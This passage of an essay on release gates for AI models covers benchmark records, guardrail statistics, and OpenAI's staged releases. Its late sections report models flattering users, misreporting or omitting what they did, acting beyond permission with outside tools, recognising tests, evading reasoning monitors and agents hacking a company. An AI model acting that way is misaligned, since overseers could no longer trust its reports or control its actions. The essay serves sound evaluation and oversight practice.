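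Al-Dahle denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, calling it "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. LeCun's quoted remarks don't contradict his denial, because a company can choose a different variant for each benchmark without training any of them on the answers.

Even if every score is accurate, this kind of selection produces a set of scores that no single model has. If variant A scores 80 on chat and 50 on coding, and variant B scores 60 and 70, a table that takes the best of each shows 80 and 70. Whichever variant a customer downloads will score 20 points below the table on either chat or coding.

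### The minimum record for a score

A team needs enough detail to run the test again and to see what differed between two runs. In the running example, the team measured both versions in the same way. Suppose instead that it had taken the baseline's 60% from an old report and tested only the candidate. The records might look like this:

| What to record | Baseline, 60% | Candidate, 66% |
|---|---|---|
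| Exact model version and provider | Model A, March release | Model B, June release |
| Model settings | High effort, temperature 0 | High effort, temperature 0 |
| Harness version, with prompts, tools and memory rules | 1.4, discards reasoning between steps | 1.5, retains reasoning between steps |
| Task set, with any exclusions | 300 tasks | 288 tasks, after removing 12 faulty ones |
| Grader version | Project tests, version 7 | Project tests, version 7 |
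| Number of attempts and how they become a score | Five per task, averaged | Five per task, averaged |
| Date, and logs of every attempt | 12 March, complete | 20 June, complete |

The records show that the task set and harness version unintentionally differed between the baseline and the candidate. If the baseline failed all 12 faulty tasks, removing them raises its score from 180 out of 300 (60%) to 180 out of 288 (62.5%). The team then reruns the baseline with harness 1.5, and it averages 187 passes (64.9%), compared with 190 (66.0%) for the candidate. About one point of the six-point gain comes from the new model.

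The other measures need the same treatment. The share of changes with a traceable source could fall from 95% to 85% because the candidate leaves worse records, or because somebody tightened the definition of "traceable" between the two counts. For reviewer minutes, the record should also include who reviewed the changes and how they measured their time.

When a language model does the grading, the record should include its exact version and instructions. Chen and colleagues name the dated release of GPT-4.1 mini that they used as a judge, set its temperature to zero and publish its prompts. Tests of citations also need saved copies of the cited pages. *AgentDisCo* (2026) does not use DeepResearch Bench's citation measure because many cited pages become inaccessible over time. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) avoids this problem by having its agents search a frozen collection of documents,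 although such a test can't measure how well an agent handles the live web.

Even with a complete record, a team may be unable to repeat a test because the provider has retired the model. The team can still grade the saved answers with a new grader, which is often enough to find out why two scores differ.

### Checking the benchmark and the audit

A reproducible score can still be wrong, because rerunning a faulty benchmark repeats its faults. Reviewers have found wrong official answers in Humanity's Last Exam and exploitable tasks in KernelBench. McGregor and colleagues look for such weaknesses before they affect a decision. They multiply the severity of each failure mode by its likelihood, reducing either number if the benchmark's developers have taken precautions.

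One failure mode that McGregor and colleagues consider is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, and so tune a system to it. The researchers give this a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, limits how often developers can run it. The researchers judge that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such limit, so its risk stays at 0.8. Another failure mode is that a developer builds the grader or the correct answers into the system under test.

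The five reviewers who scored the same benchmark all agreed on only 117 of 196 possible precautions. They disagreed mostly because of mistakes or questions that needed a subjective answer, so an audit score should come with a record of who made each judgement and on what evidence.

Automated audits can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* identifies five types of failure:

- An edit that is supposed to alter the test questions leaves them unchanged. A model then looks robust because it has answered the same questions twice.
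- The program that extracts answers picks up the wrong text, such as the "A" in "A careful reading suggests C".
- The audit scores responses differently from the benchmark it is meant to check.
- The calculation of uncertainty stops matching each item's two results with each other, so the error margin is wrong.
- The audit applies a metric that doesn't suit that type of benchmark.

*Auditing the Audit* applied six checks to its own audit of five safety benchmarks and two open-weight models. None of the ten benchmark-model pairs produced a result that qualified as confirmatory, so the audit couldn't support a firm conclusion about whether the benchmarks were good or bad. The sample is small, but one of the failures is easy to test for. Before trusting a finding that edited questions made no difference, a team can count how many questions the edit changed.

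## A promotion rule with several checks

A team that reliably measures several qualities still has to turn the results into one decision. It can add the measures together, so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another, or it can require the candidate to pass a separate check on each. These rules can lead to different decisions for a candidate like the one in the running example, which improved on two measures and got worse on three.

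### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies the change in each measure by a weight and adds the results. The team promotes the candidate if the total is positive. In this table a positive change is always an improvement, so nine more reviewer minutes count as −9. The two sets of weights are invented, one for a group building a prototype and the other for a bank.

| Measure | Change | Prototype weight | Prototype score | Bank weight | Bank score |
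|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (points) | +6 | 3 | +18 | 1 | +6 |
| Agent's time (minutes) | +3 | 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved in all five runs (points) | −5 | 1 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| Traceable changes (points) | −10 | 0.2 | −2 | 1 | −10 |
| Reviewer time (minutes) | −9 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Total | | | +9.5 | | −13.5 |

The prototype group promotes the candidate and the bank rejects it. That is reasonable if their needs differ, but the weights can also imply tradeoffs that nobody meant to accept. With the prototype weights, the six-point gain in pass rate would offset a fall in traceability from 95% to 5%.

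Equal weights don't remove the problem, because the result then depends on the units. Suppose the team adds up the percentage changes. The pass rate is 10% better, the agent's time 30% better, the five-run figure 11% worse, traceability 11% worse and reviewer time 45% worse. The total is about −27, so the candidate fails. But the team could equally well measure tasks per hour and changes reviewed per hour. The agent's speed then rises by 43% and the reviewers' speed falls by 31%, which brings the total to just above zero, so the same candidate passes.

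Companies that run many A/B tests often use a single combined measure, called an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that Spotify chose a different approach because a good combined measure takes long research and broad agreement inside the company, may not suit every part of a large business, and can give results that experimenters find hard to interpret.

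Weighing gains against losses can still be the right approach when a company makes many similar decisions. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) proposes this for supply-chain experiments at Amazon. The experimenters write down a loss function, which measures how bad each combination of outcomes would be. They combine the new data with the results of earlier experiments and compare the expected loss of each decision. Unlike the simple sum above, this method accounts for uncertainty, but somebody still has to choose the loss function.

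### Requiring every check to pass

The alternative is to set a separate margin for each guardrail metric. Suppose the team will accept a drop of up to two points in the five-run figure, a drop of up to three points in traceability, and up to five extra minutes of reviewer time. The candidate exceeds all three margins, so the team rejects it, and would do so even if the pass rate had risen to 90%.

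This rule protects each quality from being traded away, but it can produce awkward results. It rejects a candidate that gains 30 points in pass rate and loses 3.1 in traceability, yet promotes one that gains a single point and loses slightly less than the margin on every guardrail. The margins are judgements, just as weights are, but they are easier to discuss because the team can consider one measure at a time. Many reviewers could say how much extra work would be too much, while few people can say how many points of pass rate a minute of reviewing is worth.

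A team can also combine the two methods. It can use a weighted sum of pass rate and speed as its target metric if it is willing to trade one for the other, and protect traceability and reviewer time with guardrails.

### The rule in full

Measured changes include random error, so the rule has to allow for it. For each measure, let d be the average difference between candidate and baseline over n items, with the sign set so that higher is better, and let s be the standard deviation of those differences. The lower confidence bound is

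L = d − 1.645 × s/√n

If the true change were at or below some value, L would exceed that value at most 5% of the time. The team promotes the candidate only if both conditions hold:

- L > 0 for the target metric
- L > −m for every guardrail metric, where m is that metric's margin

The first condition requires evidence of an improvement. The second is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin.

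To apply the rule to the running example, suppose that each of the first three measures comes from 300 items with a standard deviation of 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Reviewer time comes from 200 timed reviews of each version, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. (The agent's time has improved, so we leave it out.)

| Measure | Change | Lower bound | Must be above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
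| Pass rate (target) | +6 points | +2.2 | 0 | Pass |
| Solved in all five runs | −5 points | −8.8 | −2 | Fail |
| Traceable changes | −10 points | −13.8 | −3 | Fail |
| Reviewer time | −9 minutes | −12.3 | −5 | Fail |

Spotify's rule for A/B tests also requires at least one target metric to improve significantly and every guardrail to pass its non-inferiority test before a change ships. It adds that no metric may get significantly worse and that the experiment must pass validity checks, such as whether the two groups of users have the expected sizes.

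### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

Many teams use a weaker guardrail and block a change only if a measure has fallen significantly. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* contrasts this test, which allows a change to ship when there is no evidence of harm, with the non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any harm is within the stated tolerance.

These invented results use a margin of two points and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each interval runs from the lower to the upper 95% bound.

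| Items | Measured change | Interval | Significant drop? | Loss over two points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.5 | −3.8 to +2.8 | No | No |
| 3,400 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | −1.9 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3,400 | −5.0 | −6.1 to −3.9 | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same measured change, but only the larger test gives the team reason to believe the loss is tolerable. In the third row, the candidate is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the team said it would accept. Spotify's rule would still block that change, because the rule also tests every guardrail for deterioration. Schultzberg and colleagues see this as protection against experimenters who set their margins too wide.

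The weaker test also lets a team get more regressions through by collecting less data. If a candidate's true loss is five points, a test with 400 items finds a significant drop about 80% of the time, but a test with 100 items finds one only 35% of the time. With a non-inferiority test and a two-point margin, the same candidate passes less than 1% of the time at either size. Testing less then mainly lowers the chance that a harmless candidate passes, from 26% with 400 items to 13% with 100.

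Schultzberg still recommends the weaker test to beginners because it needs no margin or extra data and is better than no guardrail. At Spotify, almost all teams move to non-inferiority tests within a year.

### How many items a check needs

The number of items depends on the margin, the noise and how often the team is willing to reject a harmless candidate by mistake. The power of a check is the chance that it passes a candidate that is truly as good as the baseline. For a two-point margin, a standard deviation of 0.4, a 5% chance of passing a candidate whose loss equals the margin, and 90% power, the calculation is

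n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × 0.4 / 0.02]² ≈ 3,400

The 1.645 comes from the lower bound, and the 1.282 sets the power at 90%. If each version attempts each item once, a standard deviation of 0.4 means about 16% of items pass with one version and fail with the other, since 0.4² = 0.16.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. A margin of five points needs about 550 items, and a margin of one point needs about 13,700. With 300 tasks and the same noise, the smallest margin that gives 90% power is 6.8 points, so a team that sets a two-point margin on an existing benchmark of that size will reject most harmless candidates.

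The calculation also assumes no true difference. With 3,400 items and a two-point margin, the chance of passing depends on the true change as follows:

| True change | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| One point better | 99.7% |
| None | 90% |
| One point worse | 43% |
| Two points worse | 5% |
| Three points worse | 0.1% |

A candidate that loses one point will therefore fail more often than it passes. A team willing to accept that loss needs either a wider margin or about four times as many items.

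Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number of items needed. In an A/B test, each user sees only one version, so differences between users add noise. With a 60% pass rate and two separate sets of items, the same check would need about 10,300 items for each version. A team that can't find more items can run each one several times. Suppose 0.10 of the 0.16 variance comes from run-to-run noise and the rest from real changes on particular items. With five runs per item, the variance falls to 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, and 1,700 items are enough. However, the total number of runs for each version rises from 3,400 to about 8,600.

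### What additional checks cost

A gate with many checks makes more false promotions when a candidate needs to succeed on only one of several measures. With eight independent target metrics tested at 5% each, a useless change has a 34% chance of appearing to improve at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of target metrics.

Guardrails don't need this correction, because every one of them must pass. If a candidate is truly worse by more than the margin on one guardrail, that check passes it at most 5% of the time, and the other checks can only reduce that chance. With two target metrics and ten guardrails, a team should test each target metric at 5%/2 = 2.5%, not at 5%/12 ≈ 0.4%. The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, includes "co-primary" endpoints, all of which must succeed, among the cases where the false-positive rate is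 not inflated or needs no statistical adjustment.

Schultzberg (2026) goes further in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, arguing that if a target metric has truly improved, shipping is correct even when a guardrail test passes by mistake. That is wrong for a gate against hidden regressions, which is meant to stop candidates that have a real gain but also an unacceptable loss. But the 5% limit covers that case too, so his conclusion about the correction holds.

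Requiring a candidate to pass every guardrail can block good candidates. If ten independent guardrails each have 90% power, a harmless candidate passes all of them only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. At 80% power, which is common in A/B testing, the figure is 11%.

Checks that tend to pass or fail together wrongly reject fewer candidates. If all ten always agreed, the candidate would pass 90% of the time. Independence was a fair approximation at Spotify, where Schultzberg examined 1,296 experiments with a median of four guardrails each. In the 398 experiments where he could estimate the correlation between metrics, the median was close to zero. Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly across models, but this doesn't reduce wrong rejections, because a candidate exactly as good as the baseline fails checks only through random error, and errors on separate sets of items are independent.

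The most direct remedy is to give each check more power. To keep the overall chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate at or below β, Schultzberg and colleagues give each check a power of

1 − β/(G + 1)

where G is the number of guardrails and the extra 1 is for the target metric. With ten guardrails and β = 0.1, each check needs 99.1% power. That raises the number of items from about 3,400 to 6,400, less than double, and the chance that a harmless candidate passes all ten independent guardrails rises from 35% to 91%.

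Schultzberg and colleagues tested this correction by simulating experiments with five target metrics and five guardrails, aiming for 80% power overall. They also included deterioration tests and checks on the experiment itself. For a change that was good on every measure, the share of simulations in which it shipped was:

| Design | Independent metrics | Strongly correlated metrics |
|---|---|---|
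| No correction | 26% | 62% |
| Stricter significance levels only | 32% | 76% |
| Corrected significance levels and power | 86% | 95% |

The correction protects against the worst case, so it collects more data than necessary when metrics are correlated.

If more data would cost too much, the team could widen every margin from two points to three. A harmless candidate would then pass all ten checks 97% of the time with 3,400 items, but the team would have to tolerate larger losses. The team could also keep full non-inferiority tests for the qualities that matter most and check the rest only for significant drops. Those weaker tests need their own correction, because ten independent ones at 5% each would wrongly block 40% of harmless candidates.

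Removing guardrails also helps, as long as the team also stops consulting them. Schultzberg and colleagues observe that experimenters often leave a metric out of the formal test because it would need too large a sample, then consult it anyway when they decide. The metric then affects the decision without any control on the risk of a mistake.

### Setting the margins

A margin should be based on the consequences of a loss. For non-inferiority trials of drugs, the European Medicines Agency requires sponsors to justify each margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and offers no general rule for choosing one. It also uses an error rate of 2.5% where we have used 5%, which would raise the 3,400 items above to about 4,200. The agency has drafted a replacement for its guideline, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), and took comments until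 May 2026.

In the running example, each one-point loss of traceability means four more changes a month to recheck by hand after a faulty prompt, or about 80 minutes of work. If the company will accept up to four extra hours, the margin is three points.

The margin a team wants for reviewer time can be too small to test in practice. For every 100 tasks, reviewers now spend 1,200 minutes on 60 accepted changes, or 20 minutes each. If they could spare 20% more time, they would have 1,440 minutes for the candidate's 66 changes, or about 21.8 minutes each, so the margin should be just under two minutes. But with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a two-minute margin needs about 1,240 timed reviews of each version for 80% power, which is more than 800 hours of work. A five-minute margin needs only 200 of each. The team may have to accept a five-minute margin before release, knowing that this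 could overload its reviewers, and keep timing reviews afterwards.

Schultzberg thinks the discussion about margins improves decisions more than the test does, since it makes people state how much of one thing they would give up for another. The discussion only helps if it happens before the results arrive, because a team that has already seen traceability fall by ten points can easily persuade itself that a ten-point drop is acceptable.

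### When a limit should be absolute

A margin compares the candidate with the baseline, so it works poorly for rare, severe failures. Suppose the baseline deletes a customer's database in one task out of 1,000. A two-point margin would let the candidate do so in 21 out of 1,000. Even a margin of zero would accept the baseline's rate, which may already be too high.

For such failures, the team can set an absolute limit, such as no deleted databases in a fixed number of trials. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their average reliability score for the same reason. If the agent causes no severe failure in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of such failures is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a severe failure.

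A limit of zero failures will sometimes reject an agent that is safe enough. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. When the harm is severe, investigating that failure is usually worth the delay. The team can also remove the agent's permission to delete databases, which protects customers better than any feasible amount of testing.

Absolute limits also suit requirements that don't depend on the baseline, like the accuracy targets in MLPerf or a contract that promises a reply within 15 seconds. But they are a poor substitute for comparing the candidate with the baseline. A rule that at least 80% of changes must be traceable would pass the candidate in the running example, even though its 85% is ten points below the baseline.

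### NVIDIA's gate

NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* describes a release gate in NeMo Evaluator, the company's software for testing models. Users can run the gate to decide whether a compressed model can replace the original. They supply both models' results for each benchmark item and a policy file that assigns each benchmark to a tier.

| Tier | Largest drop allowed in the example policy | Can it block a release? |
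|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 point | Yes |
| Supporting | 1.5 points | Yes |
| Advisory | 1.5 points, for information | No |

The gate matches the two sets of results, calculates the change on each benchmark and compares it with the limit. The verdict is GO if every critical and supporting benchmark passes, and NO-GO if any of them exceeds its limit or is missing. If none fails but at least one lacks enough data, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. Treating a missing benchmark as a failure is sensible because a team could otherwise pass the gate by skipping an inconvenient test.

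The policy can also limit the relative drop on difficult benchmarks. A one-point drop is minor for a model that scores 80%, but it is a tenth of the score for a model at 10%. In the example policy, a model that scores below 20% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, may lose at most 2% of its score, which is 0.2 points for a model at 10%. The competition has only 30 problems, so with one attempt at each, one more wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 points and blocks the release.

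The gate's main weakness is that it calculates a 95% confidence interval but, by NVIDIA's definitions, passes a benchmark if the measured change is within the limit. The evidence counts as insufficient only if there are fewer than ten paired items or the item-level results are missing. In NVIDIA's sample output, a graduate-level science test passes with a drop of 0.8 points because its limit is one point. If that test had 200 questions and a standard deviation of 0.4, the lower bound would be −5.5 points, so the result would not rule out a loss several times larger than the limit.

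Much of what the one-point limit detects is noise. Under the same assumptions, a candidate with a true loss of three points would pass about a quarter of the time. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would fail about a third of the time, and would pass three such benchmarks less than a third of the time.

Comparing the lower bound with the limit would stop most of the false passes, but it would require larger benchmarks. Compression often changes few answers, which reduces the number of questions needed. Singh found a median churn of 4.8% for one company's compressed versions of Llama 3.1. At that rate, a check with a one-point margin needs about 4,100 questions for 90% power. A team with a smaller test could pool several related benchmarks into one check, or state that it can only rule out larger losses.

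NVIDIA's gate has no target metric, so a candidate can pass without improving on anything. That makes sense for compression, where the change is made to save memory. Similarly, Spotify tests only guardrails when a team already intends to ship a change and only wants to verify that nothing goes wrong.

### A gate with five fixed thresholds

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a gate that Alexandre Maiorano built for a multi-agent marketing assistant. The gate compares each build with fixed thresholds, not with the previous version.

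| Measure | Required | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | 100% in every run |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers with a source, where one is needed | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

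The gate returns PROMOTE if a build meets all five thresholds and ROLLBACK if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold. Anything in between gets HOLD, which sends the build to engineers. Over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 of 38 runs, rolled back two, and held none.

Maiorano set most of the thresholds well below the system's normal performance to avoid blocking builds unnecessarily, so a build could perform much worse than usual and still pass. The share of answers with a source dropped from 100% to 90% and then to 86% over three late runs, and the gate promoted all three. The set of test questions also changed in those runs, so we can't tell whether the system got worse. A gate that compared the old and new versions on the same questions could have distinguished a regression from a harder test.

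A gate also needs to specify whether higher or lower is better for each measure. The paper's pseudocode treats higher as better for every measure, including response time. As written, it would hold or roll back any build that responded in under 15 seconds, and all 38 did. The recorded decisions show that the real gate didn't work this way, but a team that copied the pseudocode would get a gate that favors slow responses.

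To find out which checks mattered, Maiorano removed some of them and recalculated the 38 decisions. Without the check on sources, the gate would have promoted both of the builds it had rolled back. Removing the safety check changed none of the decisions, but no build in the period had failed that check, so this doesn't show that it is useless.

The removal test is also partly circular. The two builds count as severe failures because their source coverage was below the gate's limit, so removing that check was bound to let them through. They came from the first two runs and had the same 50% coverage, so they may reflect a single fault. A more informative test would introduce different faults, such as a missing safety instruction or a broken search tool, and record which checks caught each one.

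### When the gate and a model judge disagree

Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on individual responses with those of two people and a model judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The gate had rejected 20 of the 60 sampled responses and accepted 40. Neither the people nor the judge saw the gate's verdicts.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepted | 31 | 9 |
| Gate rejected | 13 | 7 |

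The gate and the judge agreed on 38 of the 60, or 63.3%. Two graders can agree often by chance if both accept most responses, so Maiorano used Cohen's kappa, which compares actual agreement with chance agreement:

κ = (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) ≈ 0.13

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.578 is the agreement we would expect if the gate and the judge decided independently, each at its own overall acceptance rate.

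Maiorano says the figure is low because the two graders check for different faults. The gate had rejected 16 of the 20 responses for taking too long and the other four mainly for going to the wrong agent. The judge could not detect either fault from the text. The judge rejected nine responses that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented features, cut-off answers and replies in the wrong language.

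This is a good reason to use both graders, but it also raises doubts about the gate. All seven responses that both graders rejected were slow. Without the 16 slow responses, the gate rejected four of the remaining 44 and the judge rejected nine others, and kappa falls to about −0.14. In this sample, the gate caught none of the faulty content that the judge found in on-time responses, so the gate's high rate of completed tasks is weak evidence that the answers were good.

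The judge could also have been wrong, and it belongs to the same model family as the system it judged. But the two people agreed with the gate about as poorly as the judge did, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00. They agreed only modestly with each other, with a kappa of 0.36, so part of the problem may be that Maiorano's criteria for a good answer were unclear. The team would need people to settle the disputed cases and write down their reasons before making the judge's verdict a sixth check.

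## Human judgement, staged release and the power to block

A gate tests only for losses that somebody has thought of. To catch others, a team can have experienced people use the candidate before launch, release it to a small share of users, wait before expanding the release, and monitor real use. The team can also keep the baseline ready in case it has to switch back. These steps depend on someone noticing a problem and having the authority to act.

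### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert use before launch | Odd tone, poor judgement and other faults visible in a session or two | Rare faults, and problems for people unlike the experts |
| Release to a small share of users | Faults that depend on real tasks and habits | Faults that users like, overlook or don't report |
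| Waiting period | Effects that build up over days or weeks | Anything that nobody records during the wait |
| Monitoring after launch | Faults too rare to show up in a small release | Faults that leave no trace in the data |

Suppose 20 experts each hold 30 conversations with a candidate. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100 will almost certainly appear in those 600, but one that occurs in one in 1,000 has only a 45% chance of appearing. Even if it appears, the expert still has to recognise it.

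A limited release produces many more conversations, but the team learns about most of them only through ratings and complaints. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and users report 1% of the faults they encounter, a million conversations will contain about 100 faults and produce about one report. Users are even less likely to report a fault that pleases them.

Waiting helps only if people use the candidate in the meantime. The caching bug in Claude Code affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a trial of a few days could have included such sessions. Code that is hard to maintain, however, may cause no trouble for months.

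Rollback, which means returning users to the baseline, limits how long a loss lasts, provided the old version still works with any data the new one has changed. It doesn't detect losses, and it can't restore a deleted file or reverse a decision someone made on bad advice.

OpenAI has released several recent models in stages, mainly for security reasons. At the US government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it continued testing during this preview, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with it. GPT-6 Astra went first to organisations in a security access programme and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These early users are well placed to find security problems, but they probably use a model differently from someone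 asking for personal advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One change in the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

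An invented example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the two answers earn

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The frank answer scores higher when the weight w is below about 0.29, and the flattering answer scores higher when it is above that. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.2 would therefore not change which answer training favours, but raising it again to 0.3 could make training favour the flattering one.

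OpenAI's four kinds of check gave these results:

| Check | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | For launch |
| Expert testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Against launch, but outweighed |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users; none tracked sycophancy | No block |
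| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | For launch, and decisive |

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The A/B results, which decided the matter, were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had trained the model partly to earn the same kind of rating, so the model was likely to get good ratings in the test whether or not its answers had improved. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were better.

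OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was not behaving as expected. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Staff noticed the problem fairly quickly through monitoring, but by then everyone had the new version. A two-day rollout leaves little chance to stop while only a small share of users has the update.

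### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to let faults in behaviour block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain the known limitations of small updates. For some launches, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model early and give direct feedback.

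OpenAI has changed most clearly in what it publishes about small updates. In 2025 it did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, and its release notes gave too little information. By contrast, *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is a separate system card for new versions of two existing models. It labels them by month because people using the Codex coding tool still had the July versions. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) does the same for an October update and has sections on hallucination, mental health and deceiving users.

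The evidence on sycophancy tests is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on safety, health, hallucination and alignment (how closely a model follows what people intend), but none of their headings mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results, or under another name, perhaps in the simulated mental health conversations that both cards include.

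OpenAI seems to have added to its honesty tests. The October card has a section called "Blocker Deception", a heading that doesn't appear in the September card for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have renamed an old test. The limited previews of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra resemble the promised alpha phase in some ways, but OpenAI chose the participants, whereas it had described an open invitation to volunteers.

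The promise to block launches had its most visible test in September 2026.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, and less "lazy", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had regressed by being more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and by going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

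These losses may be connected to the gain. Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. An agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle completes more tasks, but some obstacles are restrictions it should respect. A benchmark that scores only completed tasks would reward the agent for getting past those restrictions as well as ordinary obstacles.

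OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. The inconvenient timing makes it more credible that the decision was a real use of the power to block, but doesn't show that the 2025 promises caused it. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that incident alone might have led to a similar decision.

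Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. The block didn't apply to every GPT-6.1 model, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* refers to API prices for a smaller one, GPT-6.1 Sol. The next Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after the announcement.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
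|---|---|---|
| Reported gains | Writing, long tasks, less laziness | 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 on one of scientific work, both at under a third of the cost |
| Reported losses | More deception about its actions, more acting without permission | More omission of known obstacles when reporting on its work, lower resistance to jailbreaks before adjustment |
| Decision | Held back | Released |

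The losses reported for GPT-6.2 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose summary the blogger thezvi quotes and discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reported that both 6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. It had also found that the 6.2 models were easier to jailbreak (to prompt into ignoring their safety rules), and had then changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

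Leaving out known obstacles is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI could still have applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 if 6.2 lost much less honesty than 6.1 and had no comparable problem with permission. Jain's statements don't give 6.1's scores or any limit it exceeded, so outsiders can't tell whether 6.2 met the old standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

The card also contains two findings that make the other safeguards less dependable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which raises the chance that it behaves differently in real use. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and OpenAI relies on such monitoring to catch what its tests miss.

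Users and commentators complained about other problems. In a later post, thezvi judged that reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were mostly negative and that the model often misunderstood what people wanted. Every, a company whose 30 staff try new models on their own work, called the model a step back for writing and said it stopped too early when building software. Other users praised it, especially for mathematics. Sam Altman said OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

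These reports don't establish a regression, because nobody compared the two versions on the same tasks, and the people who post about a model aren't a random sample. But a team could test Every's complaint about stopping too early by counting how often each version abandons a task it has permission to finish. If OpenAI made 6.2 more cautious to correct the faults in 6.1, it may have brought back some laziness.

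A measure called "alignment" can also differ from what users mean by the word. The post cites a SemiAnalysis benchmark on which Astra's alignment score was 37.6%, four times the previous best, partly because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The blogger still considers the model fairly misaligned because it pursues whatever an automated grader would reward. The score and the blogger's judgement can both be right, since a model can ask permission on an insurance task without understanding what the user wants.

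### Who can block a release

In April 2025 OpenAI's expert testers could advise against a launch but had no power to block it.

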